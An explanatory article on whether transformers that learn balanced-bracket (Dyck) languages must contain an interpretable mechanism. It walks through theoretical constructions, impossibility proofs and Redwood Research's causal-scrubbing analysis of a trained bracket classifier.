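# Does solving a task imply an interpretable mechanism inside a transformer?

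## What would it mean for solving a task to imply an interpretable mechanism?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and predicts something about it, usually which symbol comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on transformers. Researchers also train much smaller ones on a single artificial task to study them. A popular task is checking whether brackets are balanced, as they are in "[()]" but not in "([)]". The rule can be stated in one sentence, a few lines of code can generate as many examples as needed, and a small transformer can learn to follow the rule almost without error.

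If a task has a short rule and a network gets nearly every case right, then presumably the network has learned the rule, and someone who examined the network would find the rule's steps inside. This inference matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain neural networks by their internal computations. Whether it is sound depends on what counts as finding the steps, and on whether the inference is about one network, most networks or all of them.

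### How a transformer turns symbols into a prediction

The input arrives as tokens, the units that the model handles; in a bracket task each bracket is one token. The model converts every token into a list of numbers, a vector, and from then on keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. This running set of vectors is the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as two additions:

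h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as the layer receives it, Attn is the layer's attention module and MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron") is its feed-forward part. Because every step is an addition, the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything that the parts have written so far, and a researcher can ask of each part separately what it contributed. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which complicates the picture only slightly for a fixed input.)

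Attention moves information between positions. An attention module contains several heads, and each head computes three vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at the others and converts the scores into weights, using a function called softmax that makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

A = softmax(QᵀK / √d)

where Q and K hold the queries and keys and d is the size of the head. The grid of weights A is the head's attention pattern. Each position then receives an average of the value vectors, weighted by its own row of the grid. In a model that predicts the next token, a mask blocks every position from drawing on later ones. A head that reads brackets might put nearly all its weight on one earlier bracket, or it might spread the weight evenly over everything so far. Such patterns are easy to draw as a heatmap,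 which is one reason why people so often look at them first. The feed-forward part, by contrast, works on each position alone and transforms whatever attention has gathered there.

All the numbers in these operations, the weights, start out random. Training adjusts them to lower a loss, a score of how bad the predictions are. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied transformers that learn brackets this way, and the slides by Wen and colleagues include a worked example. After the prefix "([](" a model might give probability 0.4 to ")", 0.3 to "[", 0.2 to "(", 0.05 to "]" and the remaining 0.05 to the special start and end symbols. If the next bracket is ")", the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln 0.4, or about 0.92, at that position. Training reduces the sum of these losses over all positions and many strings. The sum never reaches zero,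 because an opening bracket would also have been legal here. The best a model can do is match the true probabilities and give none to "]", which is illegal after this prefix.

The loss measures only the network's output probabilities, unless researchers add a penalty on large weights. Without that penalty, two transformers that give the same probabilities get the same loss, even if their attention patterns differ.

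### Brackets, depth and the stack

The set of correctly nested bracket strings is called the Dyck language. Dyck-k has k types of bracket. The depth at a given point in a string is the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed.

The textbook way to check a string uses a stack, a pile where items can be added or removed only at the top. The algorithm reads the string from left to right and puts each opening bracket on the stack. At each closing bracket, it checks that the bracket on top of the stack matches, then removes it. For "[()]", the stack grows to "[(", the ")" removes the "(", and the "]" removes the "[". The stack ends empty, so the string is valid. For "([)]", the stack grows to "([", and the string fails at its third symbol because the ")" does not match the "[" on top.

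With one type of bracket, a string's validity depends only on its depth, the number of brackets opened so far minus the number closed. The string is valid if the depth never falls below zero and ends at zero. For example, "())(" has two opening and two closing brackets, but it is invalid because its depth runs 1, 0, −1, 0. With several types, depth is not enough. It runs 1, 2, 1, 0 in both "([])" and "([)]", but only the first is valid. A model that handles several types therefore needs some way to determine the top of the stack, which is the most recent bracket still open.

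Researchers set the task in two forms. In one, the model sees a whole string and classifies it as valid or invalid. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analysed a classifier of this kind. In the other, the model predicts the next bracket at every position, where at most one closing bracket is allowed, the one that matches the top of the stack. Wen and colleagues use this second form and limit the nesting depth, noting that nesting in natural language is also shallow. Many people would expect a model that solves this form to show stack-like attention, in which each position attends mainly to the top of the stack.

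### Short and faithful

Every trained transformer has a mechanism, if "mechanism" means only the steps by which its parts turn an input into an output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a record of every operation the network performs on a given input is always available as an explanation. They call this the straightforward explanation, and it amounts to a formal proof that the input yields the output. It is also close to useless, because the records for "[()]" and "" are equally long lists of multiplications and additions, and neither helps anyone predict what the model will do with a third string.

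If any mechanism counts, solving a task trivially implies one. The question is substantive only if the mechanism's description must also be short enough for a person to follow and accurate enough to predict what the model does.

In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue that understanding a network requires a short description of how it works. All the weights and operations of an image classifier, they say, describe it completely, but someone who has them still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. They compare networks to games. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but three rules are enough for unbeatable play, whereas nobody knows a compact way to judge a position in Go. They suspect that networks that do what people do resemble Go, because most of what such a network holds is miscellaneous facts about the world (their example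 is what everyone knows about balloons), which don't compress. They were writing before most of the work on transformer circuits, and they allow that someone may still find a compact language for describing trained networks.

Recognizing the balanced brackets of a Dyck language is a simple task, like tic-tac-toe, so the task's complexity is no reason for pessimism here. But the network may still be more complicated than the task. A program can reach the right answer by a roundabout method that takes pages to describe and get the same test score as a simple program.

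An explanation must be understandable as well as short. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They want a human-readable explanation whose length grows more slowly than the number of the network's weights and does not grow with the number of inputs. A lookup table of bracket strings fails the second length condition because it needs an entry for each input. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) defines interpretability as the ability to explain in terms that a human understands. It also mentions a stricter standard, simulatability, which a model meets when a person can run through its processing in their head in a short time. How accurate an explanation must be depends on its use. An engineer who wants a guarantee needs more precision than one who wants a rough way to steer the model, and a more precise explanation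 is usually longer.

An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term, if its intermediate steps also match what the model computes at each layer. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction. The stack procedure is a behaviourally faithful account of any perfect bracket model, since both give the right answers. But no number of correct answers can establish whether it is also explanatorily faithful, which is what matters for inferring a mechanism from success.

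### Three things that can be clear or opaque

People may mean different things when they call a model interpretable. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) proposed three levels for studying any information-processing system, and they help to separate these meanings. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves; *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) adds the question of what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns how the system gets from input to output, including the intermediate states it passes through. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), which applies the scheme to AI, describes the implementation level as concerning where those states and transitions are located in the system's physical parts.

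For a bracket model, the computational level is the rule relating strings to verdicts, the algorithmic level is a procedure such as a stack or a running count, and the implementation level is the weights, heads and neurons. Writers differ on where the algorithmic level ends and the implementation level begins. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* places the study of circuits at the implementation level, while Ayonrinde and Jaburi reserve that level for the matrix arithmetic, which is already fully known, and place faithful explanation at the algorithmic level. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that the algorithmic level takes work to describe because, until someone interprets a trained network, the only "algorithm" available is the whole pass from input to output.

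A model can be interpretable at one level of description and not at another. If a transformer classifies Dyck-2 strings perfectly, we know the rule it computes, but it could do so by keeping something like a stack, by repeatedly pairing off neighbours, or by a method that no textbook describes. Even if researchers establish that it computes the depth at each position and compares it with the depths of earlier brackets, which is a readable algorithm, the depth may be spread over hundreds of neurons, none of which means anything by itself. A single component can also be easy to describe while the overall algorithm remains unknown. For example, a head may attend evenly to all earlier brackets, but we can't tell from this pattern what the later layers do with the average.

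Even the top level is uncertain. A model trained on strings with one type of bracket might have learned only to check that the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal. It would pass any test that left out strings like "())(", where the numbers match but the order is wrong.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes another toy task, hierarchical equality, for which the algorithm is clear but a trained network's weights are opaque. The task is to decide whether two pairs of objects are either both matched or both mismatched. The obvious procedure compares the members of each pair and then compares the two results. A person can set a network's weights by hand so that its parts visibly correspond to these steps. In a trained network, inspecting the weights doesn't reveal whether the procedure is there. Researchers have nonetheless found a one-to-one re-encoding of a trained network's activations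 (the numbers passing through it) under which the procedure does describe the network.

How much this proves depends on how free the re-encoding is. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions and with no limit on the re-encoding, any algorithm can match any network perfectly. In its experiments, which include hierarchical equality, even untrained networks with random weights matched the chosen algorithm almost perfectly. The paper recommends allowing only linear re-encodings where there is reason to think that the network stores information linearly, and otherwise weighing the accuracy of the match against the complexity of the re-encoding. Without some such limit, finding a stack inside a bracket model would be weak evidence that the model uses one, because the re-encoding could account for the match.

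### Tools for looking inside

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from another model's activations. For example, one might train a linear probe to recover the nesting depth at each position of a bracket string. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the depth in a readable form, but later layers may not use it. A powerful enough probe may also compute the depth rather than read it from the activations, so Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing them with probes trained on random labels.

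Ablation removes or overwrites part of the computation, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, to see how performance changes. If accuracy collapses, the model depended on that part, but we still don't know what the part was doing. If accuracy doesn't change, the part may still matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes cases in which "backup" heads contributed more after researchers removed the important ones.

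Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A bracket model should favour "]" as the closing bracket after "([" and ")" after "((". If copying one head's output at the last position from the second run into the first makes the model favour ")", that output carries information about which bracket to close. In the notation of Barez and colleagues the effect of a set of parts S on an input x is

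s(x) = M(original run) − M(run with S replaced)

where M is some measure of performance, such as the gap between the scores for the two closing brackets. Patching shows where a piece of information makes a difference, but the map it yields varies with the direction of the copying. Where several parts work in series and all of them are needed, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes, putting corrupted activations into a good run exposes every one of them, while putting good activations into a corrupted run exposes only the last.

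A circuit is a subset of the model's parts and connections said to carry out one behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by checking whether the behaviour breaks without the circuit and survives when they overwrite everything else. In the circuits literature, "faithful" often means only that the circuit passes both tests. Passing shows that the subset contains the right parts, but not what algorithm they carry out. Few circuits pass cleanly. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit usually explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variance.

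### Existence, typicality and necessity

"Solving the task implies an interpretable mechanism" can make three claims of very different strength.

The existence claim is that at least one transformer solves the task by an interpretable mechanism. One example would prove it, and it doesn't have to be a trained model, because a person can set the weights by hand to carry out a known algorithm. Refuting the claim would require proving that no transformer solves the task this way, which repeated failures to find an example would not do.

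The typicality claim is that ordinary training usually produces a solution with an interpretable mechanism. Because this is a statistical claim, testing it requires many models trained from different random starts, on varied data and at varied sizes. Researchers would then use ablation and patching to test a proposed description of the mechanism in each model that solves the task. Even a thorough analysis of a single model gives only weak support, especially if researchers tend to publish the models whose mechanisms are easiest to interpret. A survey that finds stack-like attention in few models is evidence against stack-like attention as the usual solution, but every model surveyed may have some other interpretable mechanism that nobody looked for.

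The necessity claim is that every transformer that solves the task has an interpretable mechanism, which is what "implies" literally means. One counterexample would refute it, but confirming a counterexample is hard because it requires showing that no short and accurate description of the network exists, and there is no general procedure for finding the shortest description of something. Narrower versions are easier to refute. Wen and colleagues prove that a transformer can predict brackets optimally with attention patterns that reflect nothing of the task. This refutes the claim that every solver has readable attention, but it doesn't settle whether the network as a whole has a short description.

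Ayonrinde and Jaburi state an even broader conjecture. Their strong Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems, and the weak principle holds that they can understand most of it. "Most" here refers to a system's behaviour, not to training runs, so the weak principle differs from the typicality claim. They offer no argument for either version. They say that interpretability research needs something like the weak one to be true, which is a reason to investigate it but not evidence that it holds.

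For brackets, we can at least hope to prove theorems. A proof of the necessity claim would have to start from properties that every network solving the task must have. For instance, two prefixes that need different closing brackets must produce different activations somewhere. The proof would then have to show that these properties alone amount to a mechanism that a person could read.

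## What must any transformer compute to handle balanced brackets?

To judge whether brackets balance, any device that reads a string from left to right and keeps only a summary of what it has read needs different internal states for prefixes that allow different continuations. Suppose it has read "((" in one run and "([" in another. Adding "))" balances the first string but not the second. If the device were in the same state after both prefixes, it would classify "(())" and "([))" the same way and get one of them wrong. Prefixes that allow exactly the same continuations can share a state. This is the core of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about finite-state machines, which gives the smallest number of states such a machine needs for a task.

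### Counting the states

What may follow a prefix depends only on the stack. The prefixes "(", "([]" and "[](" all leave a single "(" open, so they allow the same continuations. Two different stacks never do, because the string that closes one of them in the right order fails to close the other. The machine therefore needs one state for each possible stack. With k bracket types and a maximum depth of D, there is one empty stack, k stacks of height one, k² of height two, and so on:

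1 + k + k² + … + k^D

These are the live states. One more, a dead state, covers every prefix that has already broken the rule. For k = 2 and D = 4, the sum is 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31. For k = 20 and D = 10, it is about 10¹³. If the depth has no limit, the number of states is infinite, and no finite-state machine can recognise the language.

A mechanism with ten trillion states can still be easy to describe. With k = 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of D = 10, nobody could read the full table of states, but "keep a stack with ten slots" completely describes what the table does. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) studies recurrent networks, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a vector of fixed size forward. A vector of d numbers with p bits each can take 2^(dp) values, and the task requires at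 least k^D of them, so dp must be at least D log₂ k, or about 43 bits in this example. The paper also gives hand-chosen weights that make the vector work as a stack, using close to this minimum. In the paper's own example, with a vocabulary of 100,000 and depth 3, a network with one unit per state would need about 10²⁰ units, while the stack version needs 150.

### Why a transformer need not carry the state

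In a recurrent network, later positions can learn about the prefix only through one vector. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a message between two people. Alice has the first part of the string and Bob has the rest. Alice runs the network on her part and sends Bob the resulting vector, which he uses to finish the run. If Bob needs a lot of information about Alice's part, the vector must be large.

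A transformer has no such bottleneck. Each position can draw on the vectors of all earlier positions, which include the brackets themselves, so a later position can recompute whatever an earlier one did not store. The vector that produces a prediction needs to hold very little. To predict the next bracket in the depth-limited task, a model has to distinguish only 2k + 1 situations: one at depth zero, where no closing bracket is legal; k at intermediate depths, one for each type that may be on top of the stack; and k at the maximum depth, where no opening bracket is legal. For k = 20 that makes 41 situations, compared with ten trillion stacks. With D = 4, for example, the final vectors after "((((" and "[[[(" could be identical, because the brackets further down the stack matter only for later predictions, and later positions can look them up.

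Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can classify depth-limited bracket strings only if its size grows in proportion to the length of the string, whereas a recurrent network of constant size is enough. Their proof splits the string's positions between two parties, Alice and Bob. However the positions are split, the two can compute the transformer's output by exchanging 3m(p + log N)H bits, where N is the length, H the number of heads, m their width and p the precision. A simple case shows why the exchange must be large. Suppose a string consists of adjacent pairs, such as "()[]()", and Alice holds the opening brackets and Bob the closing ones. The string is valid only if their two lists of types are the same, and no method guaranteed to be correct can check this with fewer bits than sending a whole list. So a classifier of modest width needs at least two layers to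 handle long strings.

### Dyck-1 by counting

With one bracket type, the depth alone determines whether the brackets balance, and a transformer can compute it without picking out any individual bracket. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) credits a 2020 paper by Satwik Bhattamishra, Kabir Ahuja and Navin Goyal with proving that masked attention can handle Dyck-1. The following network is one way to do it.

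Give every "(" the value +1 and every ")" the value −1, and set the queries and keys so that all scores are equal. Softmax then spreads the weight evenly, and at position i the head returns the average of the values so far:

a_i = (opening brackets − closing brackets) / i = d_i / i

where d_i is the depth. For predicting the next bracket this is already enough, because a closing bracket is legal exactly when a_i is above zero. To classify a whole string, the network must also find out whether the depth ever fell below zero. The feed-forward part therefore computes a flag at each position, max(0, −a_i), which is positive only where the depth is negative. A second layer averages the flags, again with equal weights, and the last position accepts the string if both the average flag and its own a_n are zero.

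On "())(" the averages are 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The flag at the third position is 1/3, so the mean flag is 1/12 and the network rejects the string, although its final depth is zero. On "(())" the averages are 1, 1, 1/3 and 0, so every flag is zero and the network accepts the string. Without the flags, the network would follow the equal-count rule instead of the nested rule.

Both attention patterns in this network are completely flat, so a heatmap of them would show nothing about brackets. The mechanism is still interpretable without any stack-like attention, because we can state it in two paragraphs and use it to predict the network's answer for every string.

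### Dyck-k by finding the top of the stack

For several bracket types with a limit on depth, Yao and colleagues give a two-layer network that predicts the next bracket. The first layer counts as before and arrives at d_i / i. That number is awkward to use, because the same depth gives a different value at every position. The feed-forward part turns it into a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), with

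θ(d) = arctan( d / (D + 2 − d) )

The angle depends only on the depth d. One can picture the vector (D + 2 − d, d) with both entries divided by i. Layer normalisation rescales vectors to a standard length, which removes the common factor 1/i and leaves only the direction. The dot product of two of these normalised vectors is 1 if the depths are equal and less than 1 − 1/(10D²) if they differ.

In the second layer, position i looks for the latest opening bracket at its own depth. That bracket is the top of the stack, since anything opened after it has been closed again. The score that position i gives to position j is

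20D² × (dot product of the two depth points) + j/n + 2o_j

where n is the length of the input and o_j is 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. The large first term favours equal depth, the last term favours opening brackets, and j/n breaks ties in favour of the most recent.

Take the prefix "([](" with D = 4. The depths are 1, 2, 1, 2. Leaving out the start token, the last position gives the four brackets these scores:

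| Position | Bracket | Depth | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ( | 1 | 311.0 |
| 2 | [ | 2 | 322.5 |
| 3 | ] | 1 | 309.5 |
| 4 | ( | 2 | 323.0 |

The head selects the "(" at position 4, so the legal closing bracket is ")". The "[" at position 2 is also at the right depth, but it scores lower because it comes earlier. The start token counts as an opening bracket at depth zero, so when the head selects it, nothing is open and the string may end. The head in this layer attends only to the position with the highest score, which is called hard attention. Softmax comes close to that only if the weights multiply all the scores by a large factor, because the scores of two candidates at the same depth can differ by as little as 2/n.

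The network needs the position signal i/n only to break ties, and Hayakawa and Sato (2024) show in *Theoretical Analysis of Hierarchical Language Recognition and Generation by Transformers* that the signal need not be supplied. Their networks have no positional encoding, only the mask and a start token. This could be enough because a head that spreads its weight evenly gives the start token a share that shrinks with each further symbol, so the network can work out the position from that share. In their construction for predicting brackets, the first layer recovers position, the second counts nesting depth and the third fetches the top of the stack. The required vector width grows only with log k, and the nesting depth has no limit.

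Their classifier has five layers. After recovering position, it computes the depth and the depth plus one, because a closing bracket sits one level lower than its partner. In the fourth layer, each closing bracket attends to the nearest opening bracket at the matching depth, and the layer checks that their types match. The fifth layer checks that no position failed and that the final depth is zero. The fourth layer's check may be wrong at positions after an error, but it always catches the first error, which is enough to reject the string.

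### What long strings rule out

Impossibility proofs in this area concern strings of unlimited length and depend on how attention works. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves that a transformer with hard attention in every head cannot recognise even Dyck-1 if the number of layers and heads stays fixed as the strings grow. The proof holds for weights of any size and feed-forward parts of any form.

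The argument works up from the bottom layer. Each hard-attention head reads only the position with the highest score, so fixing a small share of the input symbols can create high scores that keep the heads from attending to other positions. After this step is repeated for each layer, the output depends on at most c symbols, where c does not grow with the input length, although most of the symbols are still free. For Dyck-1, Hahn first fixes the opening fifth of the string to "(" and the closing fifth to ")". The free symbols in between can still make the string balanced or unbalanced, but the output depends on at most c of them, so the network cannot distinguish the two cases.

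This proof does not apply to the counting network, because the network's heads average over all positions. It also does not apply to depth-limited languages, because the adversary's strings never occur in them. The first fifth of each string is all opening brackets, which exceeds any fixed depth when the string is long enough.

Hahn's result is weaker for ordinary softmax attention. With fixed weights, changing one symbol other than the last alters the final vector by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the string length. But in Dyck-2, changing a "(" to a "[" early in the string can change which closing bracket is legal much later. If the output function is Lipschitz, meaning there is a fixed limit on how steeply it responds to its input, the network must give the two cases almost the same probabilities on long inputs. Its cross-entropy then stays above the best possible value by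 some constant. This limits the network's confidence but not its accuracy, since it could still give the right bracket a slightly higher probability every time. Hahn notes that proving an equally strong limit on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

Yao and colleagues avoid the Lipschitz condition by using layer normalisation, whose steepness can grow in proportion to n. After 1,000 brackets, depths 1 and 2 give averages of 0.001 and 0.002, and layer normalisation makes this difference as large as it would be in a short string. The numbers must also be precise enough to record the difference. Yao and colleagues' constructions use a number of bits that grows with log n, and they prove that no hard-attention network can do the task with slower growth, even at depth two. Hayakawa and Sato assume infinite precision, so it is an open question how far their result for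 unlimited depth applies to real models, which use 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

### Other algorithms for the same task

Yao and colleagues also give a classifier with D + 1 layers that cancels matching brackets instead of using depth to find the top of the stack. In each of the first D layers, every bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its left and on its right. If the next unmatched bracket after an opening bracket is a closing one, the network marks both as matched when their types agree and marks an error when they differ. On "[()]", the first layer cancels the inner pair and the second cancels the outer one. On "([)]", the first layer marks an error because "[" is followed by ")". A valid string has no unmatched brackets after D layers, and the last layer checks for leftover brackets and errors.

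*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a third method, by which a transformer with few layers can imitate a finite-state machine that takes T steps to read T symbols. The method treats each symbol as an operation on states and combines neighbouring operations before the state they will act on is known. For instance, the block "](()[" amounts to "remove a '[' from the stack, then add '(' and '['", whatever else is on the stack. One layer can combine pairs of blocks in parallel, the next layer pairs of pairs, and so on, so 100 symbols take about seven rounds instead of 100 steps. This works for every finite-state machine, and therefore for every depth-limited bracket language. Liu and colleagues call such solutions shortcuts. The intermediate results describe how a stretch of the string changes the stack, and they don't have to contain the stack at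 a given position until the end.

For a large class of machines, called solvable, there are shortcuts whose number of layers does not grow with the input length. They rely on the Krohn–Rhodes theorem, which breaks a machine down into simple counters and memory units, much as a whole number breaks down into primes. The general construction can require a width that is exponential or worse in the number of states. The two-layer network for brackets is far smaller, and Liu and colleagues cite bounded bracket languages as a case where attention does better than the general theory guarantees.

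### Compulsory information, optional algorithm

Any transformer that predicts brackets correctly must distinguish the 2k + 1 situations described above at the position where it makes the prediction. They must be easy to tell apart in the final vector, because the output scores are linear functions of it. The highest score among the closing brackets gives the type on top of the stack, so a linear probe for that type will succeed on the final vector of every accurate model. This success is no evidence about how the earlier layers found the answer.

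A model has to distinguish depth zero from depth one, and the maximum depth from everything below it, but no prediction depends directly on distinguishing depth 4 from depth 5. Even when a model contains the exact depth, that information may hardly matter. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) could read the depth from the activations of models trained on the large case, with k = 20 and D = 10, but removing it had little effect on accuracy (*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*).

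The rest of the mechanism can vary. A transformer can look up the top of the stack by depth, cancel pairs from the inside out, or combine blocks of the string. Wen and colleagues show that for some two-layer networks, optimal prediction requires only that matched brackets balance each other out, which can happen even with uniform attention.

These constructions prove the existence claim for Dyck-1 and for depth-limited Dyck-k. With infinitely precise numbers, they also prove it for Dyck-k without a depth limit. They don't settle the typicality claim, because a person chose the weights. Training does find accurate solutions. Yao and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 700 brackets, with eight bracket types and depth ten. Networks with two or more layers were nearly perfect on new strings of the same lengths. On strings of up to 1,400 brackets, accuracy stayed near-perfect only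 when the network received position as a single number proportional to i, as in the construction. Hayakawa and Sato found a similar pattern: models with positional encodings did better on the training lengths than models without them, but their performance dropped much more on longer strings. These results fit the proofs, but the failures on longer strings have two possible explanations. The network may have learned a different algorithm, or it may have learned the constructed one and failed because the position signals were new to it.

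Liu and colleagues trained shallow transformers on 19 different finite-state machines with strings of 100 symbols, and for every machine the best of 20 runs exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. In one task, moving along a line with walls at both ends, some attention heads detected the walls as the paper's construction prescribes. But the researchers point out that their proofs contain mutually incompatible ways of solving the same problems, and they do not claim that the trained networks use any of them. They were able to interpret only a few of the simplest models.

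## What has been found inside trained bracket models?

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a series of posts from 2022, gives the most detailed account of a trained bracket model. The model is a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets, all of one type, as balanced or unbalanced. It has three layers with two attention heads each, and no causal mask, so every position can attend to both earlier and later brackets. A start token precedes the string at position 0, and the model computes its classification from the final vector at that position.

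About 92 per cent of the 100,000 training strings were random and of even length. The rest were either special cases, such as strings of odd length, or tricky strings that other models had misclassified. The model classifies 99.99 per cent of random strings correctly but does poorly on the tricky ones. The researchers tried to explain only its success on the random strings.

### Reading the string from the right

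The process starts in head 0.0 (the first digit is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero). At each position i, this head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the bracket there and all the brackets after it. The value vectors for "(" and ")" hardly vary with position, and they point in almost exactly opposite directions. The head's output therefore depends on the mix of brackets in the suffix, the part of the string from position i to the end:

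output at i ≈ p_i · v_open + (1 − p_i) · v_close

Here p_i is the share of opening brackets in the suffix, and v_open and v_close are the two value vectors. This is nearly the previous section's counting network, except that it works from the right. That network's average over a suffix would be 2p_i − 1. The researchers think the model works from the right because its output is taken from the left end.

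A string is balanced if p_1 is 0.5 and no p_i is above 0.5. The researchers call the first condition the count test and the second the horizon test. Together they are equivalent to the nested rule, since a share above 0.5 means the suffix contains an unclosed opening bracket. According to the researchers, the feed-forward parts of the first two layers turn the shares into pass or fail signals. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the result of the count test from position 1 to position 0. Head 2.1 gathers the horizon results from all positions and attends mostly to positions that failed.

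The string "())(" shows why the model needs both tests:

| Position | Suffix | Share of opening brackets | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 |)( | 2/4 | pass |
| 2 | ))( | 1/3 | pass |
| 3 | )( | 1/2 | pass |
| 4 | ( | 1/1 | fail |

The share at position 1 is 0.5, so the string passes the count test, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 favour "balanced". The share at position 4 is 1, so head 2.1 favours "unbalanced", and the model rejects the string. For "(())" the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 0 and 0, and both tests pass. (One sentence in Redwood's write-up has the horizon test fail when a share is below 0.5. This must be a slip, because "(())" would then fail, and the formula next to it gives the rule used here.)

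The trained model departs from this procedure in two ways. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check whether the string starts with an opening bracket. This check is redundant, because a string with equal counts that starts with ")" always fails the horizon test at position 2. In ")(()", for instance, the suffix from position 2 is "(()", where the share of opening brackets is 2/3.

The other departure is that head 0.0 gives some attention to the brackets before position i. What it computes is closer to an adjusted share:

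adjusted p_i = b · (share before i) + (1 − b) · (share from i onwards)

The weight b depends on the position and on the length of the string, but the researchers prove that this never changes the verdict on a whole string. If half of all the brackets are opening ones, the parts before and after the cut cannot both have a share of opening brackets above 0.5. The head gives the suffix more weight than its length alone would justify, so the adjusted share rises above 0.5 exactly when the true share does. If the counts are unequal, the adjusted test can miss a failure. In ")))))(", the true share at the last position is 1, but the head may attend mostly to the closing brackets before it, in which case the count test has to reject the string.

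### Testing the account by swapping activations

Redwood developed causal scrubbing to test explanations of this kind. If a head encodes only the result of the count test, its outputs on any two strings with the same result should be interchangeable. If a part plays no role, replacing its output with the one it gives on any other string should make no difference. Causal scrubbing swaps outputs at random wherever the explanation allows it, all at the same time, and measures how much worse the model performs.

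Suppose the string is "())(" and the explanation is the simplest one, in which heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the result of the count test, head 2.1 carries the result of the horizon test, and nothing else contributes directly to the verdict. The procedure could take head 1.0's output from a run on "(())" and head 2.0's from a run on "()()", because both strings, like "())(", have equal counts. It could take head 2.1's output from a run on "((((", which also fails the horizon test, and everything else from a run on a random string. None of these outputs comes from a run on "())(", but if the explanation is right, the verdict should still be "unbalanced".

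The researchers prefer such swaps to setting a part's output to zero or its average. Later layers may never have received those values in training, so any drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input. An activation from another string is one the model does produce, and swapping it in removes only the connection with the string being tested.

They score an explanation by the share of the loss that it recovers:

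loss recovered = 1 − (loss after swaps − loss of the intact model) / loss with shuffled outputs

The shuffled baseline pairs each string with the model's output for a random other string, which gives a loss of 4.30. The main results were:

| Claims tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
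| The same, with the check of the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| With the check, and how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their result from head 0.0 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| With the check, and how head 2.1 combines the positions | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with adjusted shares | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| How all three heads get their results, with adjusted shares | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| None (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

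The broad description of the three heads scores well, and adding the check of the first bracket improves the score. But it falls as the claims about how the heads get their information become more specific. This is partly because head 2.1 detects a failure anywhere in the string. To test the claim about how this head combines the positions, the procedure draws its input at each position from a different string, up to 40 in all. If even one of these inputs carries a sign of imbalance that the explanation leaves out, the model may reject a balanced string.

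The 72 per cent for the most detailed version sounds better than it is. About 26 per cent of the test strings were balanced, so a model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.573, less than half the scrubbed model's 1.22. One of the researchers made this comparison in a later comment, but still considers the explanation meaningful. The original model is very confident, and the scrubbed version stays confident when it is wrong, which greatly increases the loss. Giving the right answer a probability of 0.001, for example, produces a loss of 6.9 on that string. The researcher expected that rescaling the scrubbed model's outputs would make it much better than the constant guess, but did not report trying this. A colleague who had written software for the project replied that outsiders could not be expected to care about such numbers without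 a very extensive justification. The accuracy figures partly support the researcher's view, since the scrubbed model is right 82 per cent of the time and always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74 per cent of the time.

The explanation leaves out some known behaviour. If head 2.0's output depended only on the count test and the first bracket, it would favour "balanced" for strings that fail only the horizon test, but it favours "unbalanced" for about half of them. The researchers have some evidence that head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and passes this information to head 2.0 through position 1, a route they treat as unimportant in their explanation.

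### What a good score can hide

A vague explanation can get a perfect score. The claim that the model's output reflects whether the string is balanced recovers 100 per cent of the loss, because it allows swaps only between strings that are both balanced or both unbalanced. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a follow-up by other researchers, gives the example of an explanation that treats a whole part of a network as "sorts the list". The test can't show whether that part uses quicksort or mergesort. Finding out requires claims about the intermediate steps, and for the bracket model those were the claims that lowered the score.

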